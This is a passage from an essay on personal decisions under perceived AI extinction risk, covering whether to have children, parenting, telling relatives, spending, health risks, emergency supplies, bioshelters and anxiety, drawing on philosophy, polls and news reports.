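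The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His example is a 14-year-old girl who has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, he would never have existed, so as long as his life is worth living, her choice was not worse for him. Parfit still thought it would have been better if she had waited, because a later child would have had a better life. The same reasoning gives a couple who expect the danger to pass by 2032 some reason to wait. But if the danger will be just as great then, or if a catastrophe would prevent the later child from existing at all, that reason largely disappears.

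Wise reaches a similar view without the philosophical argument. She thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born. She writes that most children seem to be having a pretty good time from about the age of one, so even five or ten years would be worthwhile. Her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This is weak evidence, since very few happy children would tell a parent otherwise.

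A contributor to the forum thread *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* points out that any child will most likely die eventually, with or without AI, and says that parents don't spend their days mourning in advance. This is a sensible reply to the dread, but it doesn't settle whether having a child is ethical, because it would apply equally to a child who was certain to die at three.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects the idea that a good life automatically makes up for the harms in it. In a 1999 article she imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island, because he has no other way to share his wealth with the people there. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander is glad overall to have the gold, but the man has still hurt someone without consent, and only to give them a benefit they could have done without. Shiffrin thinks parents do something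 similar, because every life includes serious harms that the child never agreed to. She thinks having children always needs a justification, though she doesn't conclude that it is always wrong. Her critics reply that the islander could have gone on living unhurt without the gold, but a child who doesn't exist has no such alternative.

David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. His reason is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. If he is right, people shouldn't have had children in 1960 or 1995 either, so AI risk adds little to his argument. Someone who would happily have had a child in 1995 but hesitates now must be relying on some other principle.

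Rivka Weinberg's *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) is more useful to that person because it treats having a child as imposing a risk. Roughly, she thinks parents may impose that risk if they want to raise and love the child, and if it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth. Many people would accept a 17% chance of dying before 18 as a condition of being born. Far fewer would feel sure at 71%, though some would still accept.

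All these answers change if the bad outcome is worse than death. Wise says she assumes the worst case is death rather than a dystopia or torture, and that she hasn't properly thought through the alternative. Parfit's defence of the parents covers only lives worth living. A couple who fear that AI might keep people alive in misery have reason to estimate that chance separately from extinction. Even a few per cent chance of such misery could reasonably count for more than a much larger chance of sudden death after a happy childhood.

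### What fear does to births

By September 2026, 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival, according to polling cited by Shammas. No published survey seems to measure how many of them want fewer children as a result. The closest comparison is climate worry, whose effect on childbearing researchers have studied for longer.

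In the best-known survey, Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 39% said it made them hesitant to have children. Dillarstone, Brown and Flores (2023) reviewed 13 studies with about 10,800 participants, and in 12 of them people who were more concerned about climate change tended to want fewer children or none. Most of these studies compared people at one point in time, so they can't show that the concern came first. In one of the most detailed, Schneider-Mayerson and Leong (2020) surveyed 607 Americans who were already considering climate change in their decisions about children. Of these, 96.5% were very or extremely concerned about how their children would fare, and about 60% were that concerned about the carbon their children would emit. Only the first concern has an equivalent in AI risk, since having a child doesn't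 make AI more dangerous.

A 20-year-old's hesitation about having children is a poor predictor of whether they will have them at 35, and even people with definite plans often don't carry them out. In a comparison of four European countries, Spéder and Kapitány found that about three-quarters of Dutch people who intended to have a child soon went on to have one, but fewer than two-fifths of Bulgarians did. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of childless Americans under 50 who said they were unlikely ever to have children, 26% named the environment as a major reason and 57% said they just didn't want to.

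Evidence on actual births is rarer. Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood followed thousands of British people over several years and found that those entirely unconcerned about the environment were roughly 60% more likely to later have a child than the most committed environmentalists. But this compares the two extremes, and committed environmentalists may differ from other people in ways the study couldn't measure. By contrast, American births reached their post-war peak in 1957, during the nuclear arms race. If fear of AI works like these earlier fears, surveys will soon find many people hesitating to have children, but births will change much less.

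### Waiting for better news

Many couples will be tempted to wait a few years to see what AI does. How much this lowers their chance of having a child depends mainly on the woman's age. Habbema and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a couple has a 90% chance of having at least one child without IVF if they start trying when she is 32, and about a 75% chance if they start when she is 37.

Suppose a couple in which the woman is 32 think there is a 30% chance that by 2031 they will learn something about AI that would make them decide against having a child. Waiting lets them avoid a choice they might regret in those cases. In the other 70%, they still want a child, but the delay has lowered their chance of having one by 15 percentage points. Overall, there is about a 10% chance that waiting leaves them without a child they want. Waiting looks better if they would regret both mistakes equally,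 but parents who receive bad news in 2031 will already have a four-year-old whom they probably wouldn't wish away, so the 30% overstates the regret. If no news that could plausibly arrive by 2031 would change their minds, waiting gains them nothing.

jefftk, the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who is married to Wise, suggests that AI could be a reason either to delay children or to have them earlier. He would ask how much of the wish for a child depends on distant rewards, such as seeing them grow up or having grandchildren. People who mainly look forward to bedtime stories have a reason to start early. He would also consider how he would feel if children conceived a few years later had advantages from embryo selection or genome editing. That second reason for delay is weaker because it requires the technology to work, regulators to allow it and the couple to be able to afford it, all before their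 fertility declines.

Freezing eggs makes it less risky to delay having children but can't guarantee a child. Aella, a researcher and sex worker well known online, has frozen her eggs while spending her savings and trying to get as much as she can out of life before an AI catastrophe, according to Rambler's *Нейросети сотрут нас всех*, a Russian summary of a Business Insider article. Her spending assumes a short future, but the frozen eggs leave her a chance of having children if she lives longer.

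### Bringing up children when the future of work is unclear

Wise and Kaufman's children were 4, 9 and 11 in October 2025, according to *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025). The families around them still expect a child to do well in school, go to a good college and have a career. Wise thinks that sequence will probably change a lot in her children's lifetimes, and compares today's parents to people training good blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, when factories were on the way. But she notes that factories took a long time to replace the older trades, so a family that stopped teaching its son blacksmithing in 1750 would have harmed him with no benefit.

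Their children therefore go to school as usual. Wise saw what life without school was like during the pandemic, and she doubts her children would be happier out of it, even if schooling turned out to be useless for work. Kaufman still prepares them for a world like the recent past, in case AI changes little. Wise has made smaller changes that the children can enjoy whatever happens with AI. The family travels more, even when that means missing school, and has got kittens.

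Taking a child out of school for a trip is much less risky than withdrawing them altogether. An American school year has about 180 days, so a two-week trip is less than 6% of it. A child who misses the whole year loses friends and routine as well as lessons, the parents lose free childcare, and the child would find it hard to go back if the forecast were wrong.

Wise asked other parents which skills and attitudes they wanted to encourage. One wants a daughter who is happy, healthy and curious. Another hopes for self-esteem, creative thinking, emotional intelligence and hobbies the child enjoys. A friend suggested that children shouldn't base their whole self-image on a future career, since careers may not exist in their present form. Most of this would have been good advice in 1995. Its main advantage over choosing a particular skill is that parents can follow it without deciding whether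 AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

It is hard to choose which skills to learn. In 2023 Mowshowitz advised people to lean towards learning to code, while admitting that earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear all looked wrong. AI has since taken over much of the routine coding that beginners used to do. Wise guesses that childcare may become one of the jobs that most need a human, but she hasn't researched this and doesn't base plans on it. For teenagers close to a decision, Kaufman would look at how AI is likely to affect the fields they like, how quickly, what regulation stands in the way, and whether the parts they enjoy would become a larger or smaller share of the job. These questions are more useful than a list of safe careers, which would soon be out of date.

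Parents disagree most about whether children should use AI themselves. Some parents Wise knows encourage it so that their children grow up "AI-native". She thinks the risk of a child falling in love with an AI, or ending up in some other strange state of mind, currently outweighs the benefit. The benefit for a seven-year-old is probably small, because today's chatbots will be very different from whatever the child uses at work in 2040. A sixteen-year-old who will be looking for a job in two years has much more to gain. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, told CNN that she is more worried about harm to children's learning and mental health now than about extinction. Concern about learning and mental health can be enough reason for a parent to limit a young child's use of chatbots, even if the parent also worries about extinction.

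### Couples who disagree

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US and supports mass protests against the AI companies. Her husband also wanted to reduce AI risk but thought such protests were ineffective, and she said their disagreement hastened their divorce, according to Rambler. "Hastened" suggests that the marriage had other problems, and only her account is on record. Even so, the case shows that a couple can agree about the danger and still fall out over how to respond.

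Partners can also disagree about how much to give up because of AI risk. Henry, the pseudonym of a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the chance of AI threatening all of humanity in the next few years at about 50%. He has given up dating to concentrate on his work and donates a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. While he is single, he can make that choice alone. In a household with two children and one salary, donating a third of that salary would need the other parent's agreement, and that parent could take the risk seriously and still refuse.

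Couples who disagree about AI risk can benefit from working out whether they differ on how likely it is, what can be done about it, or how much of their shared life it should take up. They often don't need to agree on the probability. If one partner puts the risk at 5% per decade and the other at 30%, they can still agree on a fixed sum for donations, one evening a week for meetings and an emergency fund that neither will touch.

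A couple can't compromise in this way over whether to have a child. If a 33-year-old woman wants one now and her husband wants to wait until AI looks safer, the delay reduces her chances of having a child more than his. He should tell her what would count as safer and by what date he will decide. If he can't describe any development that would lead him to say yes, his answer is no, and she needs to know that while she still has time to have a child with someone else. The same applies to a woman who keeps postponing with a partner who wants children. People who have already ruled out children because of AI should say so early in a relationship, just as they would mention a plan to emigrate.

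### What to tell children

Mowshowitz wouldn't hide AI risk from his children any more than he would hide nuclear war. But he thinks telling a child that they may not get to grow up would upset them without doing any good. Wise says little about AI risk to her children. One daughter became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has sometimes discussed AI and engineered diseases, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the Covid pandemic. Wise thinks they worry more about climate change and the loss of panda habitats because they hear about those from other people.

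Adults have made the opposite mistake before, by frightening children needlessly. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative recalls elementary school teachers describing parents dying before their children's eyes in a nuclear war and explaining that Soviet missiles could hit the principal's car. He thought it would be a miracle if he lived to be ten. None of this helped him survive a war or prevent one. Fire drills also frighten children, but they teach them what to do in a fire.

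Saying nothing to children about AI risk stops working once they hear about it elsewhere, as many have since September 2026. Rakesh Shah, who works for a cybersecurity company, told the Wall Street Journal that his teenagers had asked about a "Matrix world" at dinner (republished by Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun*). A teenager whose question is brushed off will look for an answer online, where the most frightening answers spread fastest.

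Research on climate change gives some guidance on how to answer. Ojala and Bengtsson (2019) surveyed about 700 Swedish teenagers. Those whose parents talked about climate change in a supportive way and discussed solutions tended to cope by looking for things to do and reasons for hope. Teenagers whose parents were gloomy or dismissive were more likely to play the problem down. The study can't show that the conversations caused the difference, because hopeful teenagers may also draw out better conversations. But it doesn't support frightening children into caring.

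A parent can truthfully tell a ten-year-old who asks that some scientists think very powerful AI could be dangerous, that others disagree, and that many people are working to make it safe. A sixteen-year-old can handle the parent's actual estimate of the risk and the reasons other informed people give a much lower one. The parent should probably have this conversation when calm. Shammas reports that in September 2026 a North Carolina mother took a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter to meetings with congressional staff, asked what they were doing about AI, and ended every meeting in tears. Staff can cope with that, but a child who sees a parent in tears over AI will probably conclude that the adults have given up.

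### What to tell parents and friends

Mowshowitz leans towards being honest with relatives about AI risk but doesn't think anyone has to raise the subject. He compares it to talking with a dying grandmother about heaven. He wouldn't lie if she asked whether it exists, but he thinks it would be cruel to bring it up if she hadn't. He also considers whether the relative would want to know, since some people wouldn't.

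Telling family about AI worries is most useful when it explains something they can see or would have to live with. Parents hoping for grandchildren may take a couple's delay as a rejection, or keep making plans that assume grandchildren are coming. If AI is part of the reason, telling them so is kinder than inventing money troubles. Someone who is leaving a secure job for AI safety work, and may need to borrow from a brother if it goes badly, also owes him the real reason. An 85-year-old aunt with no decisions left that depend on AI gains nothing from hearing a percentage estimate of the risk.

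Friends react unpredictably. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her group chats an interview with Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic. She told the Journal that a few friends agreed with her, while others thought she was "the weird friend". One such message does little harm, and someone may be grateful for it. By the tenth, people know what the sender thinks and will probably start skipping the messages, including any that contain real news.

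How a person states the risk also affects whether their family will listen later. If they say AI will kill everyone by 2030, they will probably be wrong, and their family may dismiss later warnings. If they say instead that they think there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance of disaster within a decade, and that they have changed jobs because of it but still pay into a pension, an uneventful 2030 won't prove them wrong. It is also easier to ask questions about a one-in-ten chance than about a certainty.

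## Use of time, health and emergency preparations

Most households that take AI risk seriously also face smaller decisions than whether to change careers or have a child. They might take a trip they have been putting off, become more or less careful about their health, or store food and water. Expecting a short future is a reason to take the trip, and hope that AI will produce cures may change which health risks seem worth taking. Stored food and water help only in disasters that people can survive.

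### Bringing experiences forward

Suppose a family is considering a $6,000 trip to Italy. If AGI leaves everyone either rich or dead, the money will do them little good in 2040. Some people who expect AGI within a decade conclude that anyone under forty should usually spend a dollar today rather than after 2050.

Others with the same forecast object that money invested now could multiply a thousandfold as AI takes off, and later buy things far better than a holiday. That would require AI to make shareholders extremely rich and small shareholders to keep their portion. Even then, a family that skipped the trip to Italy would have started with $106,000 invested instead of $100,000, and it is hard to imagine a future in which that difference determines how they live.

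The argument's bigger weakness is that it leaves out the normal future. The 35-year-old in the section on retirement, who saves $10,000 a year, would have about $664,000 at 65. Saving $6,000 less in one year would lower that by about 4%, while doing so every year would lower it by 60%.

A reasonable rule is to bring forward what is cheap, overdue or impossible later, without spending money the household would need in a normal future. A trip is cheap if the household can replace the money within a few months. Something is overdue if only habit has delayed it, like a visit to an old friend. Things usually become impossible for reasons unrelated to AI. About a third of American men aged 70 die before they reach 80, and others become too frail to travel. A son who postpones a trip with his 70-year-old father for ten years has more than a one-in-three chance of losing it. On Evan Hubinger's estimate,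 the chance of losing it to AI is about one in ten.

Someone who sees their parents for ten days a year, and whose parents will live another 15 years, has about 150 days left with them. A 10% risk of catastrophe per decade lowers the expected total to 138 days, and a 50% risk per decade lowers it to 90. At the 10% risk, five more days a year would raise the total to 207, a larger change than the risk itself makes. Josh Clymer, who was thinking of dropping out of Columbia University, told Marketplace in 2023 that he felt as if a doctor had given him a diagnosis, and that he wanted to be able to go home and hug his parents.

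People don't always think first of spending time with friends and family. Periyakoil, Neri and Kraemer (2018) asked about 3,000 Americans what was on their bucket lists. Of those who had a list, nearly 80% mentioned travel and about 17% mentioned time with friends and family.

Zvi Mowshowitz warns that living as though there were no tomorrow quickly goes badly, which fits psychological research on holidays. Nawijn and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,530 Dutch adults and found that people about to go on holiday were happier than people who weren't, but that most were no happier than the others after they returned. Much of the pleasure seems to come from looking forward to the trip, so several modest trips will probably make someone happier than one expensive tour.

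Aella, the researcher who is spending her savings, told Business Insider that her fear of AI was in some ways a relief, and that she now throws wilder parties, according to 虎嗅网's translation. Several others in the same article quoted C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people praying, working, teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. Those activities don't require spending savings, and most people can do them for decades without tiring of them. Jason Liu, an AI consultant whose injured hands ended his career as a software engineer, has taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics and travels for long periods. He still earns a living, so he could keep this up for a long time if AGI came late.

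### Taking more risks with health

In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on television that "so many AI researchers" had started smoking to show how firmly they believed that AI would cure cancer, but he named none of them (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). The story suited his argument, because he was also attacking the effective altruism movement, which he has called a doomsday cult.

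The evidence that AI researchers are taking up smoking is very weak. Avi Schiffmann, who runs a start-up that makes a wearable AI device, said that by the time smokers get lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that", but he is a founder, not a researcher, and may have been joking. *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also mentions founders who smoke partly to meet people. When others questioned the claim by Sankar, Palantir's CTO, he shared a post by Vlad Tenev, the head of the trading company Robinhood, who had only heard that more researchers were smoking (Sengupta, *Indian-origin CTO of Palantir claims AI researchers are taking up smoking*). The claim remains a rumour because, as the oncologist Vinay Prasad points out, nobody has checked whether AI researchers smoke more than other people of similar income and education.

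In *AI researchers are so confident AI will cure cancer, they started smoking*, Prasad adds that people could equally justify smoking by expecting the world to end within ten years, since either way they would escape the consequences. A cure for cancer would spare them lung cancer, but cancers account for only about a third of the deaths that smoking causes in the United States. Heart disease, strokes and lung diseases such as emphysema account for most of the rest. A smoker relying on AI needs cures for all of these before the damage is done.

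NDTV's *Researchers Have Started Smoking As They Believe AI Will Cure Cancer* reports that Dario Amodei has predicted cures for most diseases within 5 to 15 years. Marcus's *f cancer* calls Amodei's related claims about doubling human lifespans deluded. The main dispute is about experiments. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, says AI will run into a bottleneck wherever researchers need data they can't collect faster. Studying how a tumour affects several organs still requires living animals, and new drugs still need trials in people, where a five-year follow-up takes five years however quickly researchers generate hypotheses.

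Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average (Jha et al., 2013). For example, a 30-year-old who started smoking and never quit might lose the years from about 70 to 80.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss, no cures | Expected loss, 50% chance of cures by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10% per decade | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% per decade | 7 months | 4 months |

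At 50% per decade the loss is small enough that someone who loves smoking could accept it. But the table leaves out the breathlessness, infections and expense that smokers have from the start. A plan to smoke until 2031 and then reconsider would work only for someone who could stop. People who quit before 40 avoid most of the loss, but fewer than one in ten American smokers manage to quit in a given year.

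There is better evidence that expecting an early death changes how people look after themselves. The study of Huntington's carriers by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, discussed in the section on investing, also found effects on smoking and cancer screening, though a genetic test is much firmer evidence than a forecast about AI. Aella told Business Insider that she exercises less, has tried hard drugs she would otherwise have avoided, and takes more sleeping pills despite worrying about dementia. Dementia is a distant harm, but drugs can harm someone within days and exercise improves sleep and mood within weeks, so people with short timelines still have good reasons to be careful with drugs and keep exercising.

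### Taking fewer risks

Some people think the prospect of advanced AI is a reason to take fewer physical risks than their parents did. If AI soon lets people live far longer, a 35-year-old who dies on a motorcycle loses perhaps 150 years of life instead of 45.

About 31 motorcyclists die for every 100 million miles ridden in the United States, so someone who rides 3,000 miles a year for ten years has roughly a 0.9% chance of dying in a crash. If they would otherwise live another 45 years, that risk shortens their life by five months on average. If they also have a 20% chance of living an extra century, the average loss rises to about seven months. Someone who expects catastrophe at 50% per decade has only about 14 years left on average, so they lose less than two months. A keen rider may reasonably accept any of these losses, but someone who doesn't much enjoy riding has reason to stop even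 without considering AI.

Accidents, suicide and homicide cause more than half of American deaths between the ages of 15 and 44. Wearing a seat belt, not driving drunk or exhausted, and getting help for depression protect people in any future they could otherwise survive, and most of these precautions cost almost nothing.

Some optimists who hope AI will bring new cures treat a doctor's "never" as "not for five to twenty years". A patient with a stable spinal injury might therefore turn down a dangerous experimental operation and wait for a safer one. But postponing a treatment that already works is a serious mistake, because a disease such as cancer can progress before AI helps produce a better treatment.

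### Supplies for disruptions people can survive

Emergency supplies can help in a power cut, a failure of card payments, a shortage in the shops or an epidemic, but not in a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. The case for keeping them therefore depends on the probability of such disruptions rather than on p(doom), and people who disagree completely about extinction could make the same preparations. AI could make some of these disruptions more likely, for instance by helping criminals attack a bank or an electricity network.

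Governments already recommend basic emergency supplies for reasons other than AI. In October 2026 Britain started a campaign asking households to be ready for three days without essential services, advice that France, Ireland and the Netherlands also give, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The recommended supplies include food that needs no refrigeration, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a first aid kit and some cash. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting asked how people would cope if the payment systems at the local supermarket went down (Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*). Something similar happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day, and people without cash or a radio struggled to buy food or find out what was happening.

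Most households are only partly ready. In a survey of 10,791 people in Britain, 53% had a torch, 23% had an FM radio and 13% felt prepared, according to Fakti's *Britons urged to stock up on food, radios amid cyberattacks*. The missing items might cost £80, not counting food and cash, which the household can use later. If being ready for a three-day failure is worth £800 to a family, the kit is worth buying if the chance of needing it over ten years is at least about 10%. Counting shorter failures, which are much more common, lowers that threshold.

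A more thorough version might take a week and cost £300. It would add two weeks of food, good masks, a reserve of any regular medicine, and copies of documents and family photographs on an offline drive, in case a cyberattack destroys files online. The masks and food let a household avoid shops during the worst of an epidemic. At £20 an hour, the week's work is worth £700, which brings the total cost to £1,000. If the preparations would save the family £5,000 worth of trouble in a pandemic, they are worthwhile when the chance of one is at least 20% over ten years. Marani and colleagues (2021) put the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years, so a small additional risk from AI would be enough. If the work takes only a weekend, the preparations are worthwhile even without that additional risk.

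### Home bioshelters

In August 2025 Business Insider described how Henry, the safety researcher who gave up dating, planned to build a shelter against an engineered pathogen. He would buy a positive-pressure tent of the kind used for growing plants, in which a fan pushes air in so that germs can't drift through the gaps. He would put several professional-grade filters in front of the air intake and stock the tent with supplies, including three years of food, all for under $10,000. He later bought land in California for something more permanent. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, Ulrik Horn, a Stockholm entrepreneur, founded Fønix to sell ready-made shelters at $39,000. Horn, who gains as a seller when people are frightened, planned the first deliveries for 2026.

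A shelter would help a family of four only if every event in a chain happened. The chances here are invented.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Within the shelter's lifetime, a pandemic is so deadly that staying at home isn't enough | 1% |
| The family gets inside before any of them is infected | 20% |
| The filters, the fan and its power supply keep working | 50% |
| The family can safely come out before its supplies run out | 20% |
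| All four | 0.02% |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, a 0.02% chance of saving four people is worth about $10,400. Henry's tent is worth about what it costs, but the $39,000 shelter isn't, even if better engineering raises the third figure to 90%. Someone who puts the first figure at 10% would find both worth the money, so Henry's project is consistent with his 50% estimate of the danger from AI.

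The family should also compare the shelter with cheaper protection. Four rubber respirators with spare filters cost about $200. If they give a quarter of the shelter's protection, the shelter adds only $7,800 of value beyond the respirators, which is less than its price.

Water is the other difficulty. The British campaign recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day (Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?*), which comes to about 13 tonnes for four people over three years. A family can't keep that in a tent, so they would need a tap or well that still worked. Horn's main fear, mirror life, raises a harder problem. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and he thinks AI could help create them within five to ten years. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and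 spread through the environment. If they did, a family coming out after three years might find them everywhere.

### The bunkers of wealthy executives

According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI and that entering it would be optional. He expected governments to want the technology badly enough to endanger the people who built it. A bunker could conceivably help protect those few dozen researchers, but that danger doesn't give other households a reason to build one.

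In a 2016 New Yorker profile, Sam Altman described his emergency supplies and listed a lab-made virus and a hostile AI as separate dangers. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, instead writes that Altman has admitted preparing for an AI that unleashes a deadly virus. Asked about a bunker in 2023, Altman said that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong.

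These projects are weak evidence of how likely their owners think a disaster is. An executive with $100 million who spends $5 million on a bunker gives up 5% of their wealth, the same share as a household with $200,000 that builds Henry's tent. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom several billionaires consulted about their plans, compares them to people trying to build "a car that goes fast enough to escape from its own exhaust" (*Step this way and escape the apocalypse*). His criticism applies best to people who could reduce the danger with the same money. For example, $5 million would pay a safety researcher $200,000 a year for 25 years.

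### Moving house or country

James Norris, who campaigns against unsafe AI, has built a "survival sanctuary" at a secret location in Southeast Asia and offers to help others do the same, according to Holistic News. Few people go that far, but some consider a house in the countryside or a move to a distant island. Boyd and Wilson compared islands as refuges from a nuclear winter and ranked Australia and New Zealand among the best. New Zealand also kept Covid-19 out for most of 2020 and 2021, but it did so by closing its border to nearly all foreigners, so a plan to fly there when trouble starts works only for people who already have the right to live there. Money doesn't remove every obstacle either. In 2022 a New Zealand council refused Peter Thiel permission for his lodge.

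Moving to a remote area has its own dangers. Suppose the chance of a pandemic deadly enough to matter is again 1%, and that living far from a city would save a person's life in one such pandemic out of five. The move then lowers their risk of death by 0.2 percentage points. If they drive 10,000 more miles a year, they have roughly a 0.1% chance of dying on the road over ten years, which cancels half the benefit. They may also be further from a hospital and from people who would help them. In the Chicago heatwave of 1995, people who lived alone were about twice as likely to die as those who didn't (Semenza and colleagues, 1996).

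Moving to a small, safe country could also be costly if AI goes well. A government that can tax large AI companies can more easily pay people who have lost their jobs, and most of those companies are in the United States. An American who emigrates to avoid a pandemic might give up a claim on that money, though nobody knows whether any government will be generous with it.

Neither consideration justifies selling a house. Someone who already wants to live in the countryside, or near relatives abroad, can count the added safety as a small bonus. They can rent there for a year first and keep their old home or job open if possible.

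## Anxiety, grief and overwork

Most people who think AI could destroy humanity go on working, shopping and raising children much as before. A smaller number wake up with dread, grieve for a future they no longer expect, or work until they are ill. They often rate the risk no higher than the others do.

### Believing it and carrying on

In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least a fifth of the respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect it to be mostly bad for them. The question gave no date, so some may have assumed it would happen after their deaths. In the same poll, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries.

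Many of these people probably didn't have a settled view. The published answers to the question include no "not sure" option, though most other questions in the poll had one. Also, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% must have thought both likely.

Worry was higher in September 2026. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults taken days after Jacob Coxon's warning, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about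 AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

The wording of these questions matters a lot. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and larger shares were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes. When a later survey asked about "a technology" instead of AI, the figure was 41%, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. A person may be concerned because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

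The best evidence on whether people act on opinions like these comes from the Cold War. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet they seldom worried about it, and although 77% wanted both sides to freeze their nuclear arsenals, most never wrote a letter, joined a group or signed a petition. Fiske compares them to a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and went on with her normal life, which some people called brave and others called denial.

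In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Viewers and non-viewers alike thought more about nuclear war afterwards, but the effect faded within several weeks, and studies repeatedly found no change in their views on policy. The alarm of September 2026 may fade in the same way. Someone who felt it strongly should probably wait a few months before selling a house or leaving a job because of it.

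### Denial or good sense

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, called the public's calm about nuclear war "psychic numbing". He thought people knew how terrible the danger was but had shut down the feelings that should have gone with it. Fiske was more sympathetic, arguing that staying calm and inactive isn't irrational if people are right that their own activism would change nothing. She also warned that researchers who study nuclear war may wrongly assume that everyone else is secretly as worried as they are.

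Worry is useful when it leads to a decision. Someone who has chosen a savings rate, written down what would change it and scheduled a yearly review gains nothing by thinking about extinction between reviews. Setting the thought aside becomes denial when it prevents a decision. A man who changes the subject whenever his 36-year-old partner asks whether AI is the reason he won't have children is avoiding a decision that can't be put off for long. So is an engineer at a frontier company who has stopped reading its safety reports because they upset him.

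The weak point in Fiske's defence is that if millions of people each decide that one person can't matter, politicians hear mainly from the companies. She concedes that nobody knows whether citizens' action helps prevent nuclear war. The year after her review, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of missiles that had drawn huge protests, and historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed. But writing to a legislator twice a year takes an hour or two and leaves a person free to think about other things the rest of the time.

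### When the thought won't go away

In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, Toby J, an effective altruist in London, describes how his fear of AI grew over six years. In 2017 a Google DeepMind researcher told him on a country walk that AI able to do anything a human can was coming soon, but he didn't really believe it. The following summer he listened to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, while cycling round a park, but was more worried about sunburn. By February 2023 he felt a vague doom most mornings, and would stand at his window picturing swarms of killer drones on the horizon. He describes the feeling as "a dull empty sense that there is no future" rather than sharp fear.

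His estimate of the risk was less extreme than his mood. When he and a friend worked through the question a month later, he arrived at "maybe like 20%". He also lists other possible causes of the feeling, including the winter darkness, a tendency towards anxious thoughts and a project whose funding was not yet secured. Nobody can say how much of the feeling was due to AI. For someone in his position, the practical course is to deal first with whatever they can change, which is more likely to be the funding than the risk of extinction.

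He also writes about a machine learning PhD student who told him in 2021 that he expected to be killed by AI. The student's colleagues treated the idea as science fiction, which made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. A year later the student had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. This is only one case, but it is hopeful because he felt better without changing his forecast.

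Another effective altruist, whose timeline shortened by about twenty years in a few months, compared the experience to receiving an uncertain terminal diagnosis that few other people recognised. They went to counselling and found that antidepressants helped. They moved into AI work, threw more parties for people they love and spent more on enjoying life, but kept saving for retirement.

The comparison with a diagnosis applies to grief as well as fear. People may mourn the grandchildren they had assumed they would have, or a craft they spent twenty years learning. The sociologist Kenneth Doka used the term "disenfranchised grief" for losses that other people don't recognise, such as the death of a former spouse. Grief over AI clearly fits the term, since someone who mourns the future is likely to get an argument about probabilities instead of the sympathy a widow would receive. The grief is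 also hard to finish, because the future they are mourning may still arrive. Friends can offer comfort without agreeing with the forecast. When Toby J told his relatives over Easter lunch in 2023 that he was scared, they seemed concerned and perhaps a little confused, but he found it a relief to have said it.

### What therapists see and what studies measure

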